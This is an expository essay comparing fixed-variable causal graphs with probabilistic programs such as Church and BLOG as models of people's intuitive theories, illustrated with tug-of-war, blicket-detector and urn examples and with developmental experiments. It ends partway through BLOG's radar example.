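# Probabilistic programs and fixed-variable causal graphs as models of intuitive theories

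## What are the two ways of modelling what a person knows about the world?

An intuitive theory is a person's everyday, largely unstated understanding of how some part of the world works. Most adults have one for moving objects, another for other people's minds, and many narrower ones for subjects such as illness, money or sport. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, describe such a theory as a system of linked concepts that specifies what kinds of thing exist in a domain, how they relate, and which causal laws they obey. As in science, the central concepts tend to stand for things nobody can see, such as desires and forces, which people observe only through their effects. Intuitive theories also leave a great deal out, and some are wrong, such as the common belief that a thrown ball carries a force that slowly runs down.

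Psychologists have to infer intuitive theories from people's predictions and explanations. To test a guess about such a theory, they need to state it precisely enough to compute with. One way is to write it as a causal graph over a fixed, finite list of variables. The other is to write it as a probabilistic program, as *Intuitive theories* (Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, 2017) does for people's understanding of physics and of one another.

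We can compare the two using a game of tug-of-war in which Bob and Mary pull against Sue and Bill. Anyone watching will assume that each player's strength stays the same from match to match, that players are sometimes lazy, and that the team with the harder combined pull wins. If Bob and Mary win, the spectator raises their estimate of Bob's strength a little. If they then learn that Sue was hardly trying, they lower it part of the way back. In Goodman and colleagues' model, strengths average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, each player has a one-in-ten chance of being lazy in a given match, and a lazy player pulls with half their strength.

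### The game as a causal graph

A structural causal model, or SCM, is a set of variables with one equation for each. The equation gives the variable's value from the values of its direct causes. Chance enters only through outside variables, usually called noise, which have no causes inside the model. The definition comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) restates it with a proviso: the equations must have exactly one solution for every setting of the noise. They always do if no chain of causes loops back on itself. For the match, the equations are these:

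```
strength_Bob = 10 + 3 × U1              (likewise Mary, Sue, Bill: U2 to U4)
lazy_Bob     = 1 if U5 < 0.1, else 0    (likewise Mary, Sue, Bill: U6 to U8)
pull_1       = strength_Bob  × (1 − lazy_Bob / 2)
             + strength_Mary × (1 − lazy_Mary / 2)
pull_2       = the same sum for Sue and Bill
winner       = team 1 if pull_1 > pull_2, else team 2
```

The first four noise terms follow a standard normal distribution, and the other four follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The model has eleven variables and eight noise terms. Its graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Arrows run from the four strengths and four lazinesses to the two pulls, and from the pulls to the winner.

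A causal Bayes net has the same dots and arrows, but instead of an equation for each effect, it gives the probability of each value of the effect given the values of its direct causes. Both kinds of model are fixed-variable causal graphs when someone chooses a finite list of variables before asking any question.

Pearl arranges the questions one can use a causal model to answer on a "ladder". *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) lists its rungs as association, intervention and counterfactual. Association is learning from what one sees. To condition on an observation is to keep only the possible situations that agree with it. Suppose we observe that Bob and Mary win. We discard the situations in which they don't, which held half of the probability, and Bob's average strength across the remaining situations is about 11 instead of 10.

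Suppose a bribed referee awards the match to Bob and Mary however hard each team pulls. This is an intervention, which sets a variable's value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. In the model, we replace the equation for the winner with "winner = team 1" and leave the other ten equations unchanged. Seeing the team win an ordinary match would be evidence about Bob's strength, but this win is not, because the winner no longer depends on the pulls. Bob's average strength therefore stays at 10.

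A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, if Bob slacked and his team lost, would they have won if he had tried? Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats more as the definition of a counterfactual in a structural causal model (SCM) than as a method for calculating one. Suppose the strengths were 12 for Bob, 9 for Mary, 10 for Sue and 8 for Bill, and Bob slacked, so his team pulled 15 against 18.

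- **Abduction.** Work back from what happened to the noise. A strength of 12 means that U1 was two thirds, Mary's 9 means that U2 was minus one third, and so on.
- **Action.** Intervene on the variable in question, here by replacing Bob's laziness equation with "lazy_Bob = 0".
- **Prediction.** Solve the equations again with the same noise. Bob and Mary now pull 21 against 18, and they win.

A real spectator does not know how strong the players are, so abduction gives a probability distribution over noise settings, and the last step gives a probability. If the spectator knows only that Bob slacked and his team lost, the probability that they would have won if he had tried is about 40 percent. If we instead intervene before an ordinary match to make sure that Bob tries, with no past result to account for, his team wins about 53 percent of the time. The first probability is lower because the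 loss is evidence that Sue and Bill are strong, or that Mary is weak or was slacking too, and abduction carries that evidence into the imagined match.

A causal Bayes net can answer questions about observations and interventions but not, in general, counterfactual questions. Suppose half of all players slack after a pep talk and half slack without one. The talk might do nothing, or it might rouse everyone who would have slacked and annoy everyone else into slacking. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so one Bayes net covers both. But the cases differ on whether a player who slacked after a talk would have slacked without it. He would have if the talk does nothing, but not if it rouses some players and annoys others. Distinguishing the two cases requires the equations, with their noise.

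Pearl's procedure also keeps the background conditions as they were and breaks one of the laws, as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) points out. One can instead keep every law and suppose a different past, as in "if Bob had tried, he must have slept better the night before."

### The game as a program

A probabilistic program is computer code with random choices, each run of which produces one possible situation. Plenty of ordinary software uses random numbers, of course. What sets a probabilistic programming language apart, for van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, is that it also has a built-in way to condition on observations. Goodman and colleagues write the tug-of-war in a language called Church. In plainer notation their program comes to this:

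```
strength(person)    = remember: draw from a bell curve, mean 10, sd 3
lazy(person, match) = remember: true with chance 0.1
pull(team, match)   = add up, for each person in team:
                        strength(person) / 2   if lazy(person, match)
                        strength(person)       otherwise
winner(a, b, match) = a if pull(a, match) > pull(b, match), else b
```

The first two lines make the random choices. The word "remember" stands for a Church operation that makes a choice once for each name and then reuses the result. Without it, the program would draw a new strength each time it referred to Bob, so he would have no fixed strength. Laziness depends on the match as well as the person, so Bob can be lazy in one match and not in another.

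Specific people appear only in the question, not in these four definitions. When someone asks for winner([Bob, Mary], [Sue, Bill], match1), the computer needs each team's pull, which depends on the strength and laziness of each member. It draws these values as it needs them. One run might give Bob a strength of 12.1, Mary 8.4, Sue 10.9 and Bill 9.6, with only Sue lazy. The pulls are then 20.5 and 15.05, so Bob and Mary win. The record of all the random choices and values in a run is its trace. Another run produces another trace, in which Bob may be weak and Sue may not be lazy.

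*Automated Variational Inference in Probabilistic Programming* (2013) gives the probability of a trace as the product of the probabilities of its random choices, each conditional on the choices before it. In the run above, the factors are 0.1 for Sue's slacking, 0.9 for each of the three who tried, and the height of the bell curve at each of the four strengths. These eight random choices correspond one-to-one to the eight noise terms of the SCM, and for this single match the two models assign the same probability to every event.

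Conditioning works on whole runs. To find out how strong Bob is likely to be, given that he and Mary won, the simplest method is rejection sampling:

1. Run the program.
2. Check whether Bob and Mary won.
3. If they did, write down Bob's strength. If not, throw the run away.
4. Repeat until there are enough surviving runs to average.

About half the runs pass the test, and Bob's strength averages around 11 across them, as it did in the graph. Goodman and colleagues show that this procedure can be written in Church as a short, ordinary function that calls itself until a run passes.

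Rejection sampling is simple but can be extremely slow. Suppose Bob, Mary and a friend beat a team of six. Goodman and colleagues find that Bob's estimated strength rises to about 13, one standard deviation above average, which roughly matches a spectator's intuition. But with these numbers, the smaller team wins only about once in six hundred runs, and the computer discards the rest. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012) points out that, in general, the number of wasted runs can grow exponentially. Working systems use faster algorithms, but rejection sampling remains useful for defining the answer those algorithms are meant to compute.

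### What happens when a third player turns up

The graph has no dot for Alice, so if she joins Bob and Mary, somebody must add her strength and her laziness, each with its own equation and noise term, and draw an arrow from each to the team's pull. They must also rewrite the equation for that pull so that it adds up three people instead of two. The result has thirteen variables and is, strictly speaking, a new model. A second match among the original four people would need seven more variables: four lazinesses, two pulls and a winner. The match of three against six needs twenty-one in all.

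In the program, one types her name:

```
winner([Bob, Mary, Alice], [Sue, Bill], match1)
```

All four definitions stay as they were. They apply to any name whatever, and the first time the computer meets Alice's, it draws her a strength. Goodman and colleagues liken a Church program to a specification from which one could build infinitely many Bayes nets, one for each roster and fixture list. That fits the way a spectator takes in a newcomer, without having to learn tug-of-war again. (Experiments on team games, which come later, test how closely people's estimates follow such a program.)

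A causal graph doesn't have to be drawn by hand. A modeller can write a template, such as "for every player, add a strength and a laziness", and generate the graph once the teams are known. For any one match, this gives the same answers as a probabilistic program. But the general knowledge that a spectator carries over to the next match is then in the template, which is already a small program. Writing a model as code also doesn't guarantee that the list of variables can be left open. Van de Meent and colleagues begin with a deliberately restricted language, without recursion, in which a compiler can turn every program into a graph with finitely many variables. Only their second, richer language can describe models without that limit. The important difference is therefore whether somebody has to fix the list of variables in advance, and the choice between diagrams and code is secondary.

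The program can handle any set of players and any number of matches, but the kinds of causes it can consider are as fixed as the graph's. Neither model can account for a wet rope or a sprained wrist until somebody rewrites it. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) criticizes hand-built Bayesian models in general for supporting conclusions only about the variables their builders included.

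Even for the tug-of-war game, choosing between a graph and a program does not settle what the model assumes about the players. In the version that Goodman and colleagues use, everyone slacks equally often, so seeing Bob slack today is no evidence about whether he will slack tomorrow. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) contains a tug-of-war program in which each player has a personal rate of laziness, so seeing Bob slack once is evidence that he slacks often. Either assumption can be written as a graph or as a program, and experiments are needed to find out which one people hold.

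### Why map an AI's model onto a human one

People state what they value in terms of things in their own model of the world. A coach, for example, wants Bob to try hard and nobody to get hurt. An AI system that has learned to predict matches from video may rely on thousands of internal quantities, none labelled "Bob" or "effort", and may predict better than the coach does. To apply the coach's wishes to what the system predicts or plans, people need a function that turns states of its detailed model into states of the coarse, human one, so they can tell which states amount to Bob trying hard. Researchers call this function an abstraction map and the human model the target model. For the translation to be trustworthy, interventions should also give matching results in both models, a relation known as causal abstraction.

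This raises the questions of whether the fixed-variable graph or the program better describes what people know, and which of them could be the target of such a map. The first question concerns the content of people's knowledge and the inferences it supports, not how the brain carries out those inferences. *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, by Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, expressly leaves that outside its hypothesis.

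A map from what the AI has learned to a model of what a person knows can carry over only what that model can represent. The program can represent what the AI has learned about Alice, but the eleven-variable graph can't. However, the graph comes with a complete list of the variables one might set from outside, which makes it clear what a matching intervention would be. A program has no such list until it runs, and the list may change from one run to the next.

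## How much of everyday causal reasoning fits a graph with a fixed list of variables?

The tug-of-war graph had no dot for Alice, but much everyday causal reasoning involves no new people or objects. Someone whose lamp won't light considers the bulb, switch, plug and fuse, and that list rarely grows while they think. For such problems, a graph with a fixed list of variables may be all a person needs. The best evidence that people reason as these graphs prescribe comes from experiments on young children.

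### Causal maps in children

In 2000, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her students attended a weekly reading group at Berkeley on Pearl's new book about causality, as Gopnik recalls in *Causal Models and Cognitive Development* (2021). By 2004, she and her colleagues had proposed that children build "causal maps" of the world, and that causal Bayes nets describe what these maps contain. Just as an animal with a mental map of a place can take a route it has never tried, a child with a causal map can work out what an action would do before seeing anyone perform it. The proposal concerns which conclusions children draw from which evidence, not whether their minds literally contain graphs.

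Children can learn a causal map only if different causal structures lead to different observations. In one of Gopnik's examples, smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so the two effects go together in the population. But among people who smoke equally heavily, those with yellower fingers should be no more likely to get cancer. Once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects in the graph. Statisticians call this the Markov condition. A learner can apply it in reverse, by finding pairs of variables that stop being related once we hold a third constant and discarding every graph that implies otherwise. This assumes that two influences never cancel out exactly, which would hide a real arrow. Interventions narrow the choice further, since scrubbing someone's fingers does not change their risk of cancer, but getting them to stop smoking does.

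To find out whether children reason like this, Gopnik and her colleagues built the "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Blickets look no different from other blocks. (In fact a hidden experimenter works the switch.) In one experiment, 3- and 4-year-olds did two tasks:

- In the one-cause task, block A set off the machine by itself and block B did not. Then both blocks went on together, twice, and the machine lit up each time.
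- In the two-cause task, A went on alone three times and always worked. B went on alone three times, failed once and then worked twice.

In both tasks, the machine lit up all three times A was on it and two of the three times B was. Children who only counted how often each object was on the machine when it lit up would give the same answers in both tasks. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009) give the results for the 4-year-olds in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*. In the one-cause task, 91 percent called A a blicket and 16 percent called B one. In the two-cause task, the figures were 97 and 78 percent. The children had noticed that, in the one-cause task, B made no difference once A was on the machine.

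The children could also act on what they had learned. In another version, B did nothing, A set off the machine, and the experimenter put B back beside A while the music played. She then asked the children to stop the machine. They had never seen anyone do this by removing a block, yet 75 percent of the time they removed only A.

Gopnik and her student Laura Schulz tested whether children distinguish watching from intervening. Thirty-two 4-year-olds saw two puppets on sticks, for example one red and one blue, and heard that "special" puppets almost always make others move. Over six trials, the puppets moved together five times and red moved alone once. Half of the children saw the experimenter pull red's stick only when red moved alone, and the other half saw her pull it every time. The puppets moved together equally often for everyone, so association alone would lead both groups to the same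 answer. But only 5 of the 16 children who saw her pull red once consistently said that red made blue move, compared with 11 of the 16 who saw her pull it every time. A causal graph implies the same difference, because if pulling red leaves blue still, red's movement does not cause blue's, however often they move together on their own.

Gopnik counts hundreds of such studies since 2000, with thousands of children, including children from low-income families in Peru and the United States who did as well as the usual middle-class American samples. The results are strong evidence against the idea that children only associate events. They are less informative about whether children's general knowledge is itself a graph, because the experimenter supplies the list of variables. The child sees two blocks and one machine, and has just been told that blickets make the machine go. A program that worked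 for any number of blocks would produce the same graph for these two. *Cause-effect perception in an object place task* reports that most studies of human causal inference use causal Bayes nets as their standard of correct reasoning, so the choice of problems may also favour graphs.

Adults can do surprisingly badly on small graphs. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by David Lagnado and Steven Sloman in which people watched 50 trials of a system with three variables, then did no better than chance at picking the right graph out of five. Yet 4-year-olds succeed after four trials, perhaps partly because the children already knew a lot about machines.

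### Learning from a handful of trials

A task called backward blocking shows how much such knowledge matters. Two blocks, A and B, set off the machine together, and then A sets it off alone. Suppose that one block in three is a blicket, and that the machine lights up exactly when at least one blicket is on it. There are four possible graphs, depending on which blocks have an arrow to the machine:

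| Which blocks are blickets | Before any trial | After A and B together | After A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 2/9 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Only B | 2/9 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Both | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| **Chance that B is a blicket** | **1/3** | **3/5** | **1/3** |

Each trial rules out the graphs that are inconsistent with it, and the probabilities of the remaining graphs are scaled up to add to one. The chance that B is a blicket falls from 60 percent to 33 percent after the last trial, even though B is not on the machine. Now that we know A works, we no longer need B to explain why the machine lit up the first time. All the 4-year-olds who saw these trials called A a blicket, and 34 percent called B one. When A alone instead failed to set off the machine, every child concluded that B was the blicket.

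In the simplest theories of association, an event changes the strength of a cause only if that cause is present, so belief about B should not change in the last trial. Psychologists have since modified these theories to allow for absent causes. People might also follow a rule of thumb, such as assuming as few blickets as possible. Tenenbaum and Griffiths tested this in *Theory-Based Causal Inference* by varying how common blickets were. Adults first saw either 2 or 10 of 12 pencils set off a "superlead detector". They then saw two new pencils set it off together, and one of them set it off alone. Their ratings of the other pencil returned to their starting level, which was low for people who had seen 2 successes and high for those who had seen 10. A preference for few causes would have made the ratings low in both groups. Four-year-olds showed the same pattern in their yes-or-no answers.

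Tenenbaum and Griffiths also tested whether people simply set B aside once A has explained everything, and fall back on how common blickets are. In this test, no object ever went on the detector alone. A and B set it off together, and then A and C did. If one object in six works, the chance that A works is 88 percent after both trials. For B and C it is 27 percent, which is above the starting 17 percent but well below the 55 percent that B had reached after the first trial. People's ratings moved in the same directions, though slightly less than the model's.

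These calculations depend on assumptions that the trials do not supply. Nothing the children saw rules out a block that prevents the machine from lighting, or one that works a third of the time. Standard methods for learning Bayes nets from data leave such possibilities open. Griffiths and Tenenbaum kept the four graphs above but allowed each combination of blocks to have its own unknown probability of setting off the machine. They compared the result with a model in which blickets nearly always work, with an error rate of one in ten:

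| Task | 4-year-olds who called A, B a blicket | Model: blickets nearly always work | Model: any probabilities allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 91%, 16% | 99%, 7% | 54%, 27% |
| Two causes | 97%, 78% | 100%, 81% | 32%, 32% |
| Backward blocking | 100%, 34% | 93%, 41% | 33%, 25% |

The probabilities in the last column stay close to the starting value of one in three. Even after A has set off the machine by itself three times, the standard method gives A a 32 percent chance of being a blicket.

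The other standard method, which tests whether variables are independent, needs far more than four trials to detect anything. Gopnik and her colleagues suggested that children might treat each trial as though they had seen it many times. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reply that if people did this everywhere, almost any set of medical results would convince them, and that doesn't happen. Because we expect switches to work nearly every time, one flick persuades us that a switch controls the light. We don't expect people to be that consistent, so one volunteer who behaves as predicted does not persuade us of a theory in psychology.

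### The theory above the graphs

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's remedy is an abstract theory that generates the graphs and has three parts. The first lists the types of object and the properties and events that involve them. In the blicket example, the objects are blocks and detectors, and some of the blocks are blickets. The second part gives the plausible causal links, which here means that only a blicket can set off a detector. The third gives the functional form of each link, meaning how an effect depends on its causes. Here, any one blicket is nearly always enough to set off a detector. To build a graph, one lists the variables for the objects at hand, draws some of the arrows that the theory allows, and sets the probabilities.

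The same theory works for any number of objects. In a medical example in which chemicals may switch on genes, two chemicals and two genes allow four possible arrows and therefore 16 graphs. Five chemicals and ten genes allow 50 possible arrows and about a thousand trillion graphs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that no single graph can contain this general knowledge, just as no single sentence can contain the grammar of English. They reached this view while using Bayes nets throughout. Their theory plays the same role as the tug-of-war template.

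Some evidence suggests that children have expectations about which causal links are plausible. In an experiment by Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe, 4- and 5-year-olds heard about a rabbit that was scared every day for a week, ate something different each day, and always got a tummy ache. Children who heard about a single day tended to blame the food. After the full week, more of them blamed the fear, though fewer than the theory predicts.

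People also learn these rules, such as whether a machine needs any one blicket or two at once, as well as which objects obey them. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) draws this conclusion from two decades of blicket studies. It also cites evidence that people choose interventions to learn the general rule even when this does not help with the immediate task. Gopnik reports that children sometimes identify such rules better than adults do. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults must work out both which objects matter and what the rule is for a new machine, the "nexiom detector". They can test any combination of objects for as long as they like.

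In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) point out that people who know what cups do can guess what bowls do, because the two have similar properties. They object that such analogies are "at best awkward to express" in a structural causal model. A theory that includes types of object partly answers this objection, since whatever it specifies about containers would apply to both cups and bowls.

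### Graphs that repeat themselves

Modellers have several methods for defining part of a graph once and reusing it. These methods differ in what someone must specify before the list of variables is complete.

The simplest is the plate, a box around part of a graph with a number in the corner showing how many times to repeat that part. Griffiths (2004), in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, treats plates together with quantification, the logician's term for statements that begin "for every". In tug-of-war, a plate for players could contain a strength for each player, and an overlapping plate for matches could contain a laziness for each player in each match. With four players and one match, this gives the four strengths and four lazinesses of the original graph. The list of variables is fixed once we fill in the numbers of players and matches.

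Time-sliced networks, also called dynamic Bayes nets, repeat the variables at each moment, with arrows from one moment to the next. Tenenbaum and Griffiths use one to model an experiment in which a heavy block fell on a long beam and, after a pause, a trapdoor at one end sprang open. People rated how likely it was that the block had caused the door to open. Their ratings generally fell as the block's distance from the door or the delay increased. But after a long delay, people no longer rated a nearby block as a more likely cause than a distant one, and even rated it as less likely.

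In the model, the impact causes a vibration that weakens with distance. The vibration adds to small random jolts in the door mechanism, and the door opens when a jolt passes a threshold. A nearby block would shake the door hard and probably open it at once, so a long delay is evidence that the block was not the cause. A distant block would shake it gently, so a delay is less surprising. The network reproduces the reversal, whereas a simpler model in which belief just fades with distance and time does not.

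The list of variables in such a network is fixed once we choose the length of a time step and the number of steps. A question with no deadline, such as whether the door will ever open, needs an infinite graph, which a later section discusses. Each step also repeats the same variables, so the network can't add variables for an object that comes into existence partway through. If the block were a vase that shattered on the beam, we would have to include variables for the pieces in advance.

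Relational models, such as Griffiths and Tenenbaum's theory, state causal rules for types of object and the relations between them. One such rule is "a blicket in contact with a detector sets it off". Given a list of the objects, one can expand the rules into an ordinary graph. The list of variables is fixed even if we do not know which objects are related, because we can add a yes-or-no variable for every possible relation. Ten blocks and three detectors, for example, need 30 variables for contact on each trial. But we must know which objects there are. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's theory allows the number of objects to be random, but in the blicket experiments people can count the blocks. If they could not, no finite list would be sure to cover every case. The next section covers models for that situation.

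### What graphs do well

A graph with a fixed list of variables is easy to criticize because it can be drawn. A coach looking at the tug-of-war graph may notice that it has no arrow from one team's strength to the other team's laziness, and object that players take it easy against weak opponents. The dispute is easy to settle because the missing arrow implies that players slack equally often against strong and weak teams, which one can check against a season's records. One can read such independence claims from the arrows without knowing any probabilities.

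With enough records, an algorithm can also search for the graph itself. There are 25 possible graphs without loops for three variables, 29,281 for five, and more than four quintillion for ten. Gopnik warns that the search soon becomes unmanageable even for simple graphs, and is harder still for richer representations such as probabilistic languages of thought. A fixed list of variables at least makes the number of possible graphs finite. Lange and Kording point out that most everyday events have only one or a few causes that matter, so starting with graphs that have few arrows may also make the search easier.

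Correcting a mistaken causal belief may take only a small change to the graph. Most children between 5 and 7 have misconceptions about what determines how much water an object displaces, and *Do it yourself* uses this topic to study how they revise their causal models. A child who thinks a sunken object's weight matters, then discovers that its size does instead, can replace the arrow from weight to displacement with one from size.

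Finally, a graph is useful to people who do not know how a cause produces its effect. Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite a study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in which people greatly overestimated how well they could explain how things like crossbows and helicopters work. Most of us know that a mechanism exists without knowing its steps. We can still draw an arrow if we have some idea of how the effect depends on the cause. Edmond Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict that a comet would return in 1758, though neither he nor Newton could explain how the sun pulls on a comet.

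## How can a model reason about objects nobody has listed in advance?

Participants in a blicket experiment can count the blocks, but someone who hears barking behind a fence may not know whether the neighbours have two dogs or three, or whether the dog barking now is the one that barked a minute ago. A graph of this situation would need variables for each dog's size and temper, but the number of dogs is one of the things the listener has to infer.

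An open-universe model does not fix in advance how many objects exist or which observations are of the same object. The programming language Church makes such models possible with functions that can draw a property at random for any name when that name appears in a question. The language BLOG (short for Bayesian logic) does so with statements that draw the number of objects at random.

### Drawing a property when a name comes up

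Goodman and colleagues introduce Church's device with a program for eye colour. The simplest version has one line:

```
eye_colour(person) = blue with chance 1/2, otherwise brown
```

Here "person" stands for any name, so we can ask for eye_colour(Bob) even though the definition does not mention Bob. But if we ask twice, we may get blue and then brown. The operation written as "remember" in the tug-of-war program prevents this.

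In Church, this operation is called *mem*, and it gives the function a table of stored results. When we ask for Bob's eye colour, the computer looks for Bob in the table and returns his colour if it is there. If not, it flips the coin and stores the result. Programmers call this memoization, and they normally use it only to save time, since a function without random choices would give the same answer anyway. In Church, it changes the model, because Bob's eye colour is chosen at random once and then stays the same.

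A longer version adds inheritance:

```
mother(person)     = remember: make up a new name
father(person)     = remember: make up a new name
eye_colour(person) = remember:
    with chance 0.1:  blue or brown, equally likely
    otherwise:        eye_colour(mother(person)) or
                      eye_colour(father(person)), equally likely
```

The first two lines create a parent whenever the program needs one. In the third definition, one person in ten has a colour unrelated to their family's. For everyone else, the computer picks a parent and finds that parent's colour by applying the same definition to the parent's name. Goodman and colleagues call this theory of eye colour false but perhaps intuitive.

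To find Bob's eye colour, the computer follows a chain of ancestors until it reaches someone whose eye colour is unrelated to their family's. The chain has ten people on average, including Bob, and more than twenty in about one run in eight. No list of ancestors would be long enough for every run. The program can still answer questions about particular relatives. For example, if Bob has blue eyes, the probability that his mother does too is about 73 percent. Bob copies her colour 45 percent of the time. Otherwise, his colour has no bearing on hers, which is then blue half the time, so the probability is 0.45 + 0.55/2. For his mother's mother, it is 60 percent.

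The tug-of-war program uses the same device for strength and laziness. The strength table has one row per person, and the laziness table has one row for each person in each match, because the program assumes that a person's strength stays the same across matches but their effort can change. The definitions of a team's pull and of the winner make no random choices of their own and only add up and compare values from the tables. In the run described earlier, Bob had a strength of 12.1 and Sue had 10.9, and Sue slacked in match 1. Suppose the two meet alone in match 2. The computer finds both strengths in the table but no laziness values for this match, so it draws a new laziness value for each player. If both players try, Bob wins because he is stronger.

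We can also combine these functions to express evidence that nobody planned for. For example, Goodman and colleagues ask how strong Bob is, given that he and Mary beat Jane and Jim and that Jane is more than twice as strong as Mary. In a graph, somebody would have to add a variable for the comparison between Jane's and Mary's strength.

### Judging players one has never seen

Gerstenberg and Goodman (2012), in *Ping Pong in Church*, compared this program with people's judgments, using ping-pong instead of tug-of-war. Thirty adults saw 20 tournaments of three matches each. Eight tournaments were between single players and 12 were between pairs. Each tournament had new players, and after it participants rated the strength of player A on a slider from −50 ("very weak") to 50 ("very strong"). They were told beforehand that strength stays the same from game to game and that every player has a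 10 percent chance of playing below their strength in any game.

The single-player tournaments followed four patterns, and each pattern also had a mirror image in which every result was reversed:

| Results | How strong people thought A was |
|---|---|
| A beat B three times | In between |
| A beat B, who then beat C and D | In between |
| A beat B, who then lost to C and D | Weakest |
| A beat B, C and D | Strongest |

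Among the tournaments for pairs, people rated A highest in the one where four players played in every possible pairing and A's side always won. Each of the other players won once, with A as a partner, and lost twice.

Across the 20 tournaments, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the program's estimates. The median correlation for individual participants was 0.92. Gerstenberg and Goodman reversed the scale for tournaments that A lost, so these correlations do not just reflect winners seeming stronger than losers.

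The program made one wrong prediction, that people would rate A slightly higher when A beat B once and B then beat two others than when A beat B three times. People rated A about equally in the two cases, and only 16 of the 30 showed the predicted difference. The program matches the average ratings better if its players are set to be lazy more often. A single win over B is then more likely to be due to B's laziness, but B is still unlikely to have been lazy three times in a row.

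In a second experiment, 20 people rated A in ten single-player tournaments, then rated A again after an always truthful commentator revealed that a player had been lazy in one match. Ratings barely fell when B had been lazy in one of three losses to A. They fell considerably when B had been lazy in their only match and then beaten two other players. In two further tournaments, the lazy player had no connection with A and ratings stayed the same, so people were not just drifting towards the middle of the scale. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the program's predictions. The program already included a function for laziness, so Gerstenberg and Goodman did not have to change any definitions to get these predictions.

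These fits are impressive, but participants had been told two of the program's main assumptions before they started. The experiments are therefore a better test of how people combine evidence than of what they believe about games. They also cannot show that people use a program instead of a graph, because a separate graph for each tournament could give the same estimates. The program's advantage is that its four definitions cover all thirty patterns of evidence, and people likewise moved from one pattern to another without practice. A template that generates the graphs would have the same advantage. Goodman and colleagues also acknowledge that people's answers to some other questions start to differ from the program's.

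### Drawing how many objects there are

In a ping-pong tournament, the players' initials identify them. A Church function needs a name like this for each object it works on, and Church always treats different names as different objects. A listener who hears two barks from behind the fence has no names for the dogs and so faces identity uncertainty, which means not knowing whether two observations are of one object or two.

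Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) designed the *BLOG* language for models with identity uncertainty and an unknown number of objects. In a talk on *BLOG*, Milch mentions two practical uses: matching sensor readings to the objects that caused them, and working out which phrases in a text refer to the same thing.

One of their examples is an urn that contains an unknown number of balls, each blue or green. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again, and misreads the colour 20 percent of the time. Ferris, in slides on *BLOG*, gives the code, which in plainer notation comes to this:

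```
guaranteed: colours blue and green; draws 1 to 4
number of balls    ~ Poisson, average 6
true_colour(ball)  ~ blue or green, equally likely
ball_drawn(draw)   ~ any ball in the urn, equally likely
seen_colour(draw)  ~ if there was a ball to draw:
                       its true colour with chance 0.8,
                       the other colour with chance 0.2
```

The sign "~" means "is drawn from". The first line lists the objects that exist in every run. It includes the draws but no balls, because the next line, called a number statement, sets how many balls there are. That number comes from a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts and has no upper limit. With an average of 6, the urn is empty in about one run in 400, so the last definition checks that there was a ball to draw.

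The third line gives each ball a colour, and the fourth picks a ball for each draw. The value of ball_drawn is an object rather than a number or a colour. Draws 1 and 2 produced the same ball if their values are equal, and the program can compute the probability of this as it would for any other event. One can write the same model in Church by sampling a number *n*, using the numbers from 1 to *n* as names for the balls, and picking one of them at random for each draw.

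Suppose a smaller urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three balls, and two draws both look blue. If we drew the same ball twice, either it is blue and we read it correctly both times, which has a chance of 1/2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, or it is green and we misread it both times, which has a chance of 1/2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total is 0.34. If we drew two different balls, each looks blue half the time, so the chance that both do is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.

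| Balls in the urn | Chance before the draws | Chance of drawing the same ball twice | Chance that both look blue | Chance after the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.295 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The fourth column mixes 0.34 and 0.25 in the proportions that the third column gives. The last column scales the results to add to one. Two blue draws make it slightly more likely that the urn holds only one ball, because a ball usually looks the same color each time it is drawn. They also raise the chance that we drew the same ball twice from 0.61 to 0.68. If one draw had looked blue and the other green, that chance would have fallen to 0.50, and the most likely number of balls would have been three. After ten draws that all look blue, the chance that the urn holds only one ball is 0.55. We can thus learn about the number of balls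 without knowing which one we drew each time.

More precise observations make it easier to tell objects apart. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2010) uses a version in which balls weigh between 0 and 100 and the scale is typically off by about 1. Five of the ten readings lie between 81.8 and 82.9 and probably come from one heavy ball. Two more, 60.8 and 61.8, probably come from a second ball. But a reading of 64.4 is almost as likely to come from a ball of unknown weight as from the second ball.

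### Objects that produce other objects

In BLOG's radar example, an unknown number of aircraft appear on a screen as blips. Some aircraft produce no blip, and some blips are false alarms. The program has to work out which aircraft exist and where each one is going:

```
number of aircraft                 ~ drawn once
state(aircraft, time)              ~ at time 0: a starting position and velocity
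                                     later: depends on state(aircraft, time − 1)
number of blips for each
    aircraft at each time          ~ depends on state(aircraft, time)
number of false blips at each time ~ drawn separately
position(blip)                     ~ near its aircraft, or anywhere if false
```

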